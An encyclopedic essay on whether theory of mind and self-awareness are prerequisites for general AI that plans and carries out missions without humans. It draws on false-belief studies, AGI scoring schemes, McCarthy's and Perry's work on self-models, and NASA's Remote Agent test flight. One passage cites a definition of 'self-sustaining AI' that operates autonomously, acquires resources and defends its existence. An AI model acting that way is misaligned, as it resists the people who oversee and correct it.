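# Theory of mind and self-awareness as requirements for general AI that plans and carries out missions without humans

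## What the claim says and how it can be tested

According to some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and some military doctrine, a general AI could plan and carry out missions without humans only if it were aware of itself and understood what people believe, feel and expect. Psychologists call this understanding of others a theory of mind.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that many in the field think theory of mind is an essential step towards human-level AI. Theory of mind and self-awareness are also often discussed together. For example, the computer scientist Arend Hintze's list of four types of AI ends with machines that have a theory of mind and machines that are self-aware.

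General AI means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, rather than only one kind of task. A mission is a goal that someone gives a system, along with limits, and that takes many steps to reach in a world that can change in the meantime. A system works without humans, or unsupervised, when no human approves or changes its plan from the time it is given the goal until the mission ends.

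### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from work on a chimpanzee. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an individual can use them to predict behaviour. They thought people impute purpose most widely, followed closely by knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending.

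A chimpanzee named Sarah watched four thirty-second videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas. Her trainer froze each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the person had to take cement blocks off a box before moving it.

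Premack and Woodruff admitted that this experiment alone could not show that Sarah understood what the person wanted. She could not have been matching objects between film and photograph, because every object appeared in every scene. But she had reached and climbed for things in her own life, so she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Premack and Woodruff also considered empathy, meaning that Sarah chose what she would do in the person's place. They treated this as a partial theory of mind, one that covers purpose but not inferences about what the other individual knows.

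In machines, the exact counterpart of the "familiar sequence" explanation is a behaviour model, which predicts what others will do from what they did before, without reference to what they believe or want. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that chimpanzees undoubtedly form concepts of the statistical regularities in behaviour, and that crediting them with a theory of mind as well explains nothing further. Similarly, a car that predicts a pedestrian's path from thousands of earlier paths may be right nearly every time without representing anything in the pedestrian's mind. Cuzzolin correctly objects that such a system cannot explain why the person acts as they do, but a planner may not always need that explanation.

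The false-belief task is the standard attempt to tell whether a prediction of someone's behavior is based on that person's beliefs or on the facts. When the beliefs are true, both lead to the same prediction, so a correct answer is little evidence of which one was used. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner therefore used a false belief in their 1983 study. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The person being tested must then say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

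According to the abstract of their paper, reproduced in PsychTable's online catalogue entry *Theory of Mind*, no child aged three to four pointed to the original place in both of two such stories. This rose to 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains few of the failures, since the four-to-six-year-olds had forgotten where the object started in only about a fifth of their wrong answers.

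The next part of Wimmer and Perner's story bears directly on planning against an opponent. Maxi now wants to mislead a rival or help a friend. Because he is wrong about where the chocolate is, his lie will send the rival to the drawer, where it really is, and his honest advice will send the friend to the wrong place. Children who had got the first question right worked this out 85% of the time, using a belief they knew was false to predict what Maxi would say to someone else.

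Children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It is less clear what the right answers show about children's understanding. Medical Xpress (2021) describes experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius, who thinks young children use a simpler rule: someone who cannot see a thing does not know where it is, and someone who does not know will choose wrongly. With two boxes, that rule happens to give the correct answer because there is only one wrong box to choose. When the experimenters added a third box, young children split evenly between the two wrong ones. When Maxi's mother left the chocolate where it was, so that his belief was true, young children still predicted that he would go to the wrong box. Fabricius concludes that children do not understand mental representation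 until six or seven.

For machines, the exact age matters much less than the shortcut. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that chatbots also pass false-belief tasks. A pass is much stronger evidence of theory of mind if the test includes the control cases that the children got wrong, those with a third option and those with true beliefs.

The task also covers beliefs only, while the claim about missions speaks of emotions and expectations as well. Emotions such as fear alter what people do with the beliefs they have. Expectations are beliefs about what will happen next, including what the machine itself is about to do. A system may track one of these and miss another. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed a scoring scheme for general AI that files social skills under three separate headings. Knowing what would make people angry counts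 as common sense, recognising an emotion in a face counts as visual perception, and working out who knows what counts as theory of mind. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, full marks for common sense and zero for theory of mind. (It also got zero for perception, but only because the version they scored could not take in images.)

### Two meanings of self-awareness

Writers who say that a machine must be self-aware may mean either that it needs a self-model or that it needs phenomenal consciousness. A self-model is information the system can use about its own body, state, abilities, limits or authority, such as how much charge its battery has left, how far its arm can reach, how likely it is to land safely in a crosswind, or which areas its operator has forbidden. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system.

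Software that reads a fuel gauge and turns back while it has enough fuel to return has at least a minimal self-model, and no one has to suppose that it feels anything. Engineers can test what a self-model does by feeding the planner a false battery reading and checking whether its plans get worse. There is no agreed test of this kind for experience. Anyone who thinks that missions depend on phenomenal consciousness therefore has to explain what experience would add to a planner that already has all the relevant information about itself, and that looks hard to do.

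Premack and Woodruff defined theory of mind to include imputing mental states to oneself, so their definition overlaps with self-awareness. By that definition, a machine that keeps track of its own beliefs and goals would have part of a theory of mind. It is less confusing to count that ability as part of the self-model and to use "theory of mind" only for understanding the minds of others.

### Three missions without humans

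Missions described as "without humans" can still involve people to varying degrees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes "last mile" autonomy, in which people set the limits of an attack and the weapon makes only the final selection of a target, or takes over when jamming cuts the radio link. Under full mission autonomy, a system receives a broad goal, then develops and executes its own plan. Weapons that select and engage targets with no human input at that moment have existed for decades, but they provide little evidence for or against the claim because people did most of the planning before launch.

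Who else is present matters at least as much. Suppose a rover on an empty planet has to photograph a cliff and get back to a sunlit slope before its batteries run down. Dust and loose rock can upset the plan, but nothing around the rover has beliefs. The rover needs a decent self-model that covers its charge, wheel slip and the steepest slope it can climb. The only minds involved are those of the people on Earth who set the goal, and the rover has to consider what they meant only if their instructions were unclear.

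The people around a vehicle bringing supplies to evacuees don't want it to fail, but they act on what they believe. If evacuees gathered at the school yesterday, a model of their behaviour will send the vehicle there today, which usually works. But if a rumour spreads that the delivery will be at the bridge, a planner that represents who has heard it can predict that they will go there, while one that relies on past behaviour detects the change only when people start walking. Frightened people may also rush a vehicle that calm people would queue for, and other drivers expect it to give way where a human driver would.

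An aircraft facing an enemy has a harder problem, because the opponent is trying to deceive it. Whether this requires a theory of mind is still open, though it is where one would most expect the requirement to hold. Wood and colleagues describe a test by the German firm Helsing, whose Centaur software had full control of a Saab Gripen E fighter, including in air combat, against another Gripen flown by a pilot. Centaur relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. Designers using this method do not have to build in a model of what an opponent believes, though training may produce something that serves the same purpose. A single engagement is also much less than a mission, and a human on board was supervising. Most uncrewed aircraft of this kind now in development are intended to be subordinate "wingmen" under a human commander.

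### Three readings of "requirement"

On the strictest reading, "prerequisite" means that a mission is impossible without the ability in question, whether theory of mind or self-awareness, and not just that the ability makes success better or more likely. One real counterexample would refute this. It would need to be a system that completed a mission with a goal, limits and many steps, without a human altering the plan and without any sign of the ability. A rover that met these conditions for theory of mind would refute the claim that missions in general require it. Defenders could then narrow the claim to missions among people, which is fair as long as they set that scope before looking at the next case.

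They could also reply that the rover is not a general AI. But if a narrow system can complete a mission without the ability, the mission does not require it, and they still have to explain why a more capable system would need it.

On a weaker reading, the claim is that missions go worse without the ability. A single success can't settle this, so the test has to compare how the same system does on the same missions with the ability and with it removed. The experimenters have to make sure they remove nothing else, since deleting the part that models people may also free up computing time or delete useful memories. They also have to include unusual missions, because Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind could help in the "long tail" of rare situations, where past behaviour gives little to go on. A trial of only routine deliveries might miss that benefit. He leaves open how theory of mind would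 help in these situations if it is itself learned from observation. Until someone explains this, the benefit in rare cases is a hypothesis to test.

Some people mean instead that nobody should permit a system to act alone unless it has the ability. A system that completes missions without the ability does not refute this claim, because it may still be too dangerous to use. A vehicle that makes 99 deliveries and drives into a crowd on the hundredth shows that the mission is possible, but few people would want it on the road. Evidence still matters, including how often such systems fail, how badly, whether the ability prevents those failures, and whether a speed limit would prevent them just as well. But someone must then judge how much risk is acceptable, and two people who agree on every figure may still disagree about that. The Atlantic Council's interest in chatbots mostly concerns this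 version of the claim. It connects their theory of mind with "strategic empathy", the effort to understand how adversaries see their interests and threats, which it hopes will make unintended escalation less likely. That would be a good reason to want the ability in a military system, but it would not show that missions are impossible without it.

### Definitions that settle the matter by wording

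The claim can also be true simply because of how someone defines general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. A system counts as general AI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Theory of mind and planning are both part of "on-the-spot reasoning", and a system must meet thresholds for each to earn its points.

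| Ability | Share of total score | Accuracy needed | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 2% | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench (human level on both) | 0% | 2% |
| Planning | 1% | 90% on Natural Plan and 90% on PlanBench BlocksWorld | 0% | 1% |

FANToM and ToMBench are sets of questions about what people know, believe and intend. In one example, a shopper picks up a can of mouldy crisps, and the system has to say whether she is likely to be aware of the mould. Natural Plan contains everyday planning problems in ordinary language, and BlocksWorld contains problems about stacking blocks.

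Under this scheme, a machine without a theory of mind cannot be a general AI, because it can never score more than 98%. This follows from the list of items and does not show that planning depends on theory of mind. The points are added together, so a system could lose the 2% for theory of mind and keep the 1% for planning. One of the sample planning problems can be solved without theory of mind. It asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, using only direct flights, with a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has direct flights to both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik, so London has to come in the middle. The traveller spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, 7 to 10 in London and 10 to 14 in Bucharest. The friend affects the answer only through the meeting dates, not through anything the friend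 believes or feels.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another, but their example is that theory-of-mind questions require reasoning and general knowledge. It does not show that other abilities depend on theory of mind. The small percentages do not show that either ability is unimportant, because the ten broad abilities were weighted equally to favour breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would still be badly impaired.

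Unlike theory of mind, self-awareness is not required by the same list, which has no item for it in either sense. A machine could reach 100% and count as a general AI whether or not it was conscious. Neither this result nor the 2% for theory of mind is a discovery about minds.

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the ability to act alone as separate from general AI. They define "self-sustaining AI" as AI that can operate autonomously indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can design and execute multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. They write that either kind could arrive before or after general AI.

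## Early arguments that an acting machine must know its own mind, 1959 to 1995

The idea that a machine needs a self-model to act is nearly as old as AI. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped start MIT's AI laboratory, argued for it by working out what a plan must contain, since no robot of the time was capable enough to test it. In 1979 two philosophers, John Perry and David Lewis, came to a similar view by asking what it takes for a person to act on a belief.

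### A planner's model of itself

In *Matter, Mind and Models*, Minsky (1968) defined something as a model of an object to the extent that an observer can use it to answer questions about that object. If people can predict the result of an experiment without performing it, something inside them must serve as a model of the world. Likewise, people use a model of themselves to say how tall they are. To say what kind of thing they are, they need a model of that model, because the answer describes how they represent themselves.

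Minsky saw no paradox in a machine that contains a model of itself. The model does not have to contain another model, and so on without end, because it can be a simplified version of the machine that leaves out the model. A Turing machine, the mathematician's idealised computer, can even print a complete description of itself and still do other work, such as calculating what it would do in a hypothetical situation. But it cannot analyse each of its steps as it takes them, because it would never get past the first.

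So far this does little to show that missions need a self-model, because by Minsky's definition anything that answers questions about itself has one, and a mission may never raise such questions. He gave a stronger reason when he discussed planning. He thought advanced problem-solving depends on breaking a problem into parts and dividing effort and resources sensibly among them, so the machine must be able to represent and analyse its own goals and resources. A rover that splits its battery charge between driving and taking photographs does this in a small way. Minsky also doubted, without giving a separate argument, that anything much simpler would be of much use for analysing the behaviour of similar creatures, which would make the self-model a step towards a theory of mind.

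He expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about their own consciousness as people are about theirs, and thought their convictions would show only how they modelled themselves.

### The advice taker

McCarthy's first acting program, the "advice taker", existed only as a proposal in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). It would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language, draw conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that took the form of a command. In McCarthy's example, a traveller sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The car is also at home, and the airport is in the same county. One can walk around at home and drive around in the county. From premises like these, the program was to deduce that walking to the car and then driving would get the traveller to the airport. Its final deduction, "do: go from the desk to the car, walking",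 would start the action.

McCarthy thought that a machine as good as a human at finding its way around would already have in memory almost all the premises it needed to plan a trip to the airport. The exceptions were the goal, `want(at(I, airport))`, and the starting location, `at(I, desk)`. The program would get its location from a routine that answered the question "where am I?", and McCarthy proposed a rule by which wanting to be somewhere would trigger that routine. Another routine would look over the program's list of current goals and record what was on it. Even this small plan therefore required the program to know two things about itself, its location and its goal.

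The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". One of his complaints was that McCarthy let the program reason from "the desk is at home" and "I am at the desk" to "I am at home", which fails if "at" means "close to", because a long enough chain of neighbours would put everything close to everything else. This is a fair criticism of how McCarthy described the world, but the program would still need a starting position.

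### What a robot has to know about itself

Twenty years later, a fault in McCarthy's own heating system gave him a better example. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes how it was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats mistakenly "believed" that it was too cold. Neither thermostat did; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve had stuck. The household worked around this by turning the whole system off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done the same, but it had no information that its action had failed. McCarthy wanted a controller that would know whether its attempts succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Engineers later built spacecraft that diagnose themselves in much this way.

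He was happy to credit a thermostat with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He did this partly to provoke, and partly because such a simple case shows clearly what crediting a machine with beliefs involves. A thermostat has no beliefs about its beliefs, however, and McCarthy thought that programs would need those in order to reason about what they did not know and where to find it out. He distinguished four levels of self-consciousness:

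1. The machine can constantly observe or control some quantities, such as the positions of its joints.
2. Its language has a term, "I", for a lasting object that has a location and other properties, as other objects do.
3. It treats "I" as one actor among others, able to do things under similar conditions.
4. It can apply "believes", "wants" and "can" to "I", remember past situations and imagine future ones.

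By 1995 he had a longer list. "It's quite a lot," McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, wrote of the self-knowledge a robot would need to do the tasks people gave it. He set out the main items in two shorter pieces, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, and *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997). A robot should be able to observe:

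- its body, the positions of its limbs, its power supply and its communication channels;
- whether it knows a given fact, or could work it out;
- a journal of its past beliefs, observations and actions;
- its goals, in a form it can reason about as well as obey;
- its intentions, so that it can ignore possibilities they rule out;
- how it came to hold each belief, so that it can revise the belief if the grounds for it change;
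- its whole state of mind so far, treated as an object it can think about;
- which goals it can achieve now and what choices it has.

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, required a planning agent to check that it has both the physical prerequisites of a plan and the information needed to carry it out. For example, a robot that plans to phone Mike to tell him a meeting has moved needs his number as well as a working telephone. If it doesn't have the number, it can add a step before dialling, such as asking a colleague for it.

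The robot cannot conclude that it lacks Mike's number just because it finds no entry under "Mike", since it may have stored separately that Mike is staying with Mary and what Mary's number is. To be certain, it would have to show that the number does not follow from anything in its memory. But everything follows from a set of contradictory sentences, so the robot would also have to show that its memory is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy borrowed a way around this from Gödel. The robot assumes that its existing beliefs are consistent and shows that, if they are, the number does not follow from them.

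A practical robot could settle for much less. It could search its memory for a second and then ask, even if this meant occasionally asking an unnecessary question. Some plans can even leave a question unanswered until later. McCarthy pointed out in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that experienced air travellers rarely ask in advance how to get from one flight to the next, because they trust that the airport will have signs. In both cases the planner still needs some record of what it doesn't know yet.

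McCarthy argued that a robot needs each item on his list because the item is useful, but useful items are not always necessary. A robot can complete a short errand without a journal. A programmer can also write a rule in advance that the robot should go home after three failed attempts, so that it need not know why it failed. The case for McCarthy's list is strongest for long missions with problems that nobody foresaw. He himself called his remarks "somewhat speculative", since hardly any AI system then had self-knowledge of this kind.

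McCarthy used "consciousness" to mean the part of memory that a program reasons with, so his list describes a self-model. He did not think robots also needed phenomenal consciousness. In a later version of the abstract of his 1995 paper, he wrote that if believers in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are right, robots apparently won't need qualia to do anything humans do.

### Other people as minds or as machines

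McCarthy also asked early on when a planner would need a theory of mind. He wrote that if a goal depends on other people's cooperation, or on overcoming their opposition, the planner may have to find out what they want and predict that they will try to get it. Bargaining is harder still. But McCarthy thought that a behaviour model, which treats people as machines whose responses the planner knows, was often good enough. A shop assistant will hand over goods in exchange for their price, whatever the assistant's hopes in life, and might resent a customer who tried to exploit those hopes. The planner may still have to credit someone with knowledge, as when it rings an airline clerk because the clerk knows the timetable.

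In the 1979 paper, McCarthy made a stronger claim, using a thought experiment set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Patterns in the grid can act as computers, and he imagined robots made of such patterns that know the rule and the starting state of their whole world. They still could not predict each other by simulation, because a simulation inside the world runs more slowly than the world itself. McCarthy claimed that a robot that wanted to compete or cooperate would therefore need to attribute beliefs and purposes to the others, but he admitted that he had no idea how to prove it. The conclusion doesn't follow from the failure of simulation alone, because the robots could also predict each other from past behaviour, as his own shopper does with the assistant.

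### Robots without human-like emotions

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that emotions arise from the way motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. For example, when something fulfils or violates one motive, it can disturb the processes that other motives started. On this view, any robot that has several motives and must deal with a changing world may end up with something like emotions.

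McCarthy disagreed, and the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces his reasons from the 1995 paper. He thought that emotions affect people's reasoning by controlling which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts about its target and ways to attack it. This changes what people decide, because they often draw conclusions that they would drop if they had more facts in mind. In humans the mechanism is chemical and comes from our animal ancestors. He argued that it would not appear in an intelligent machine unless a designer made a special effort to imitate it, perhaps with a number for "level of fear" that determines which sentences the robot considers.

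McCarthy also thought that giving robots humanlike emotions would be a bad idea. A robot that panics reacts to danger without weighing it, whereas a designer can include the right response to danger among the robot's goals and rank it against the others. He also warned that a robot's subgoals should never come to dominate the goal they serve, as happens in humans when an aim that a child adopts to please its parents outlives that purpose. Finally, if robots looked sad, bored or angry, people, starting with children, would treat them as persons, and robots would probably end up with some status in society. McCarthy thought society was already complicated enough without that.

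The two sides may disagree more about vocabulary than about design. A low-battery warning that interrupts everything else the robot is doing comes close to the kind of disturbance Sloman and Croucher had in mind, and McCarthy could accept it as a high-priority goal. But he opposed a mechanism that lets whole classes of ideas in or out without control. His advice also concerns only the robot's own emotions, and a robot without emotions might still need to predict what frightened people will do.

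### The shopper and the two gods

In 1977, McCarthy imagined a robot that would act as soon as its memory contained a sentence such as "I should emit output X now". "I" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry, in "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), argued that no other kind of word can replace them in explaining action.

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until he realised that the sack was in his own trolley and stopped to fix it. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was about him, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

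That new belief cannot be restated without "I" and still explain why Perry stopped. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings "I" back in. The same is true of any description, even "the only bearded philosopher in the shop", because he might not realise that it fits him. Perry gave parallel examples for time and place. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon stays in his chair until he realises that it starts now. A lost hiker who wrote the guidebook to the area knows the way out from every lake, but cannot set off until he works out which lake he is standing beside.

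Perry concluded that we have to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, and that state explains why they will all look in their own trolleys, although each believes something about a different person.

Lewis went further in "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se", also from 1979. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, knowing one's own place in the world is something more than knowing every fact about it. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place *de se*, "about oneself", and Lewis took them to consist in ascribing a property to oneself. He suggested that the gods might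 not know which they are because they see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. A program that receives the pictures from every robot in a warehouse might be in that position, unlike a robot with a single camera.

### Whether the indexical is essential

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), replied that Perry's examples show nothing special about "I". Lois Lane wants to interview Superman but ignores Clark Kent because she doesn't know they are the same man. Philosophers have known since Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth century that people can believe something of a person under one name and not under another. On this view, Perry made the same ordinary kind of mistake, but about himself. Ofra Magidor, in "The Myth of the De Se" (2015), found that the usual arguments for treating first-person thought as special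 either repeat this puzzle or rest on assumptions we have no good reason to accept.

Cappelen and Dever also described how an agent could act without first-person thoughts. It has impersonal beliefs and desires about the world, and a set of actions it can perform. If one of those actions would bring about what it wants, the agent performs it. It doesn't need to identify itself as the one who will act, because it can't perform anyone else's actions.

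Defenders of Perry answered with an example from his earlier paper "Frege on Demonstratives" (1977). A bear is about to attack Perry. He and a friend both believe this, and both want him to survive. Perry curls up, and the friend runs for help. Dilip Ninan, in "What Is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?" (2016), argued that this differs from Lois Lane's mistake, because the two friends may agree about every name and description and still act differently. The sceptics can reply that the two act differently because they can do different things, since the friend cannot curl Perry up. This reply works for the bear case, but in the supermarket Perry could have fixed the sack at any time, so there the sceptics have to appeal to mistaken identity. José Luis Bermúdez, in "Yes, Essential Indexicals Really Are Essential" (2017), objected that an impersonal explanation of someone's action works only if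 that person knows who they are.

Ruth Millikan had already taken a position between the two in "The Myth of the Essential Indexical" (1990). She agreed that agents need a way of representing themselves that directly affects what they do, but argued that it need not work like the word "I", whose reference changes with the speaker. An inner name is enough if it is connected in the right way to the agent's own movements.

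### What a robot needs in Perry's three cases

The lost hiker lacks an estimate of his position. A robot with a map, a satellite receiver and control of its wheels has one, and can set off at once. The estimate may be just two numbers, with no label for whose position they are, because the receiver sits on the robot and the commands go only to the robot's own wheels. Similarly, a clock connected to a scheduler gets the professor to his meeting. Perry himself accepted something like this in "Thought without Representation" (1986). He wrote that people who never leave their country or hear about the weather elsewhere can think "it is raining" without any idea of the country in the thought, because the rain they deal with is always in that country.

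The shopper's problem is different. Suppose a warehouse robot follows a trail of oil to find the robot that is leaking, but goes round in circles because the leak is its own. It already knows its position to the centimetre, so a better estimate won't help. It has to recognise that the leaking robot is the machine whose wheels it controls. It could compare the trail with a record of its own route, or receive a message that Unit 7 is leaking and look up its own number. Either way, it needs an entry for itself that it can compare with information about other robots, as at McCarthy's second level.

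The entry must also have the right link to the body. If a technician copies Unit 7's memory into Unit 8 and forgets to change the number, Unit 8 will stop for repairs whenever it hears that Unit 7 is leaking. Replacing "Unit 7" with "I" throughout Unit 8's memory would not prevent this if the program still uses the old number to decide which messages are about "I". This supports Millikan's view. Cappelen and Dever would have the engineer build the same machine as Perry's defenders would. They can point out that "Unit 7" is an ordinary name, while Perry's defenders can point to the link that makes it the robot's own.

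A position estimate connected to the motors is enough as long as the robot's own sensors supply everything it needs to know about itself. It is not enough when the robot has to recognize itself in someone else's description. Suppose a convoy receives the order that the vehicle with the damaged axle should go last. A dispatcher who knows which vehicle that is can send the order to it alone, and the vehicle can obey without working out that the description fits it. Without such a dispatcher, the vehicle has to work this out for itself.

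## Spacecraft that planned their own work, 1980 to 2005

A radio signal can take 21 minutes to reach Mars and hours to reach the outer planets, so a spacecraft may have to handle a problem before anyone on Earth knows about it. This gave space engineers a practical reason to build the kind of machine McCarthy described, which keeps track of its own condition and plans accordingly. They also wanted to save labour. Several hundred people on Earth worked on operating NASA's Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, and the operators had to specify major navigational changes 16 days ahead.

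### What NASA thought an explorer would need

*Space Exploration*, a chapter of NASA's 1980 study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, proposed a craft that would do most of this work itself. NASA would send it to Titan, Saturn's largest moon, around 2000. It would spend five years there choosing its own landing sites and experiments, as a rehearsal for missions to other stars, where an answer from Earth would take years to arrive.

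The study team listed twelve things the craft must be able to do. Most concern its surroundings and its scientific work, such as picking interesting sites, navigating, handling samples and testing hypotheses. Three concern the craft itself: maintaining its pointing, temperature and radio links; budgeting its energy; and diagnosing and repairing its own faults. It would also have to predict changes in itself. For example, releasing a probe changes the orbiter's mass and balance, so before the release it should prepare to correct its steering.

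The team thought forming new hypotheses would be the hardest part, because the AI systems of 1980 could only choose among hypotheses a programmer had supplied. An invented mission log illustrates what they wanted. As the craft approaches Titan, it finds signs of a thick atmosphere, which should blur the line between day and night, but the line is sharp. Further measurements also point to a thick atmosphere. Once in orbit, the craft maps a mountain range running roughly along the line and adopts the hypothesis that their shadow makes the line sharp.

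The twelve abilities do not include understanding other minds. The team noted that "intelligence" can cover emotion and fantasy as well as knowledge, but considered only rational abilities such as "knowing" immediately relevant to space exploration. The craft would need natural language only to report its findings to people. Another chapter, *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, came closer to a theory of mind by calling for "models of the users" so that a satellite returns the data they need. But such a model could be as simple as a record of each scientist's past orders, which would make it a model of their behaviour rather than their minds.

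### How Remote Agent worked

The twelve abilities were only what engineers expected to need. NASA tested a more modest version of the idea in May 1999, when it let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to try out new technology. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but Remote Agent worked from goals. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists just two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the craft's path through space, and run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

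The planner and scheduler started with these goals and the craft's current state, then added activities until its plan met the goals without breaking any rule in its model of the craft. For example, Deep Space 1 had to photograph asteroids to work out its path. The planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the photographs, and added the turns that would point the camera at each one. The model also had rules for running the engine: it took 2,416 watts, the craft had to point in a constant direction throughout, and the engine had to be on standby immediately before and after. If the planner reached a dead end, it went back and tried a different choice.

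The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan. Its model therefore included the planner itself, so that each plan could set aside time for making the next one. This is a small example of what Minsky meant when he argued that an advanced problem-solver must represent its own resources.

The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands and checking that they had the intended effect for as long as the plan required. If the camera had to stay on for an hour and went off halfway through, the executive tried to turn it back on. If it could not in time, it put the craft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the fault.

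The third part, Livingstone, worked out the craft's condition. Its model of switches, valves, thrusters, sensors and other components listed the states each could be in and the readings to expect in each state. When the executive issued a command, Livingstone predicted the resulting readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of states that fitted them.

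If the executive turned off a switch but a sensor still showed current, the switch might be stuck. Because its model included sensors, Livingstone could also consider that the switch had worked and the sensor was wrong. It then used the same model to find the easiest way to restore whatever the plan needed, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. McCarthy's heating controller had lacked this information about whether its actions had succeeded.

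Livingstone did not need a complete diagnosis to recommend a response. If the craft drifted off its heading, Livingstone could infer that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed without identifying which, and recommend a different steering mode that would work in either case. Most components also had an "unknown" state, to cover faults that nobody had foreseen.

### The test flight of May 1999

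A two-day test began on Monday 17 May. Engineers simulated faults by feeding the software false readings, which it could not tell from real ones. The first surprise was that the planner's search for a plan took a different course than in rehearsals. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces this to a file of asteroid targets that differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one rehearsed.

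Next, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent replaced its plan with one that left the camera running. It turned the craft towards the asteroids, photographed them while out of contact with Earth, and started the engine.

On Tuesday morning the engine did not stop when it should have, because two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programming error that caused this deadlock had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground. The craft was in no danger, and the operators collected information about the problem before ending the test. By then the experiment had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

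The team found the cause that afternoon and wrote a correction, but the project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team spent the night designing and testing a six-hour run with three simulated failures, which Remote Agent carried out on Friday. A lost message then left the software with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error was harmless and the run achieved the remaining objectives.

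Both mishaps are evidence about the value of a self-model. Livingstone's model covered the craft's hardware but not the processes inside the executive, so it could not diagnose the deadlock, and people had to notice that the engine was still on. The wrong engine estimate is weaker evidence against the need for an accurate self-model, since it suggests that a machine can be mistaken about itself and still succeed if the rest of the mission doesn't depend on what it got wrong.

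The team monitored the flight around the clock, could shut the software down with a single command, and had to show that operators could change its goals from the ground. Remote Agent controlled only some of the craft's systems, mainly the engine, camera, pointing and a few power switches. But for long stretches it made, carried out and replaced plans without anyone approving them.

This did not persuade everyone to let spacecraft act alone. Mission operators were less comfortable with planning on board than with any other part of the technology. Bernard and colleagues admitted that their own alarm over the first plan mirrored the critics' objections. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the project a technological success but a "political disaster", and said that no interplanetary craft had been under fully autonomous control since. The operators worried that they could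 not predict what the software would do, a problem that more testing might have helped with but a theory of mind would not have.

### Earth Observing-1

NASA had more lasting success in Earth orbit, with the satellite Earth Observing-1. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes the satellite's Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which had been running on board since January 2004. The software's parts resembled Remote Agent's. One analysed images, a planner called CASPER revised the schedule, and an executive carried it out.

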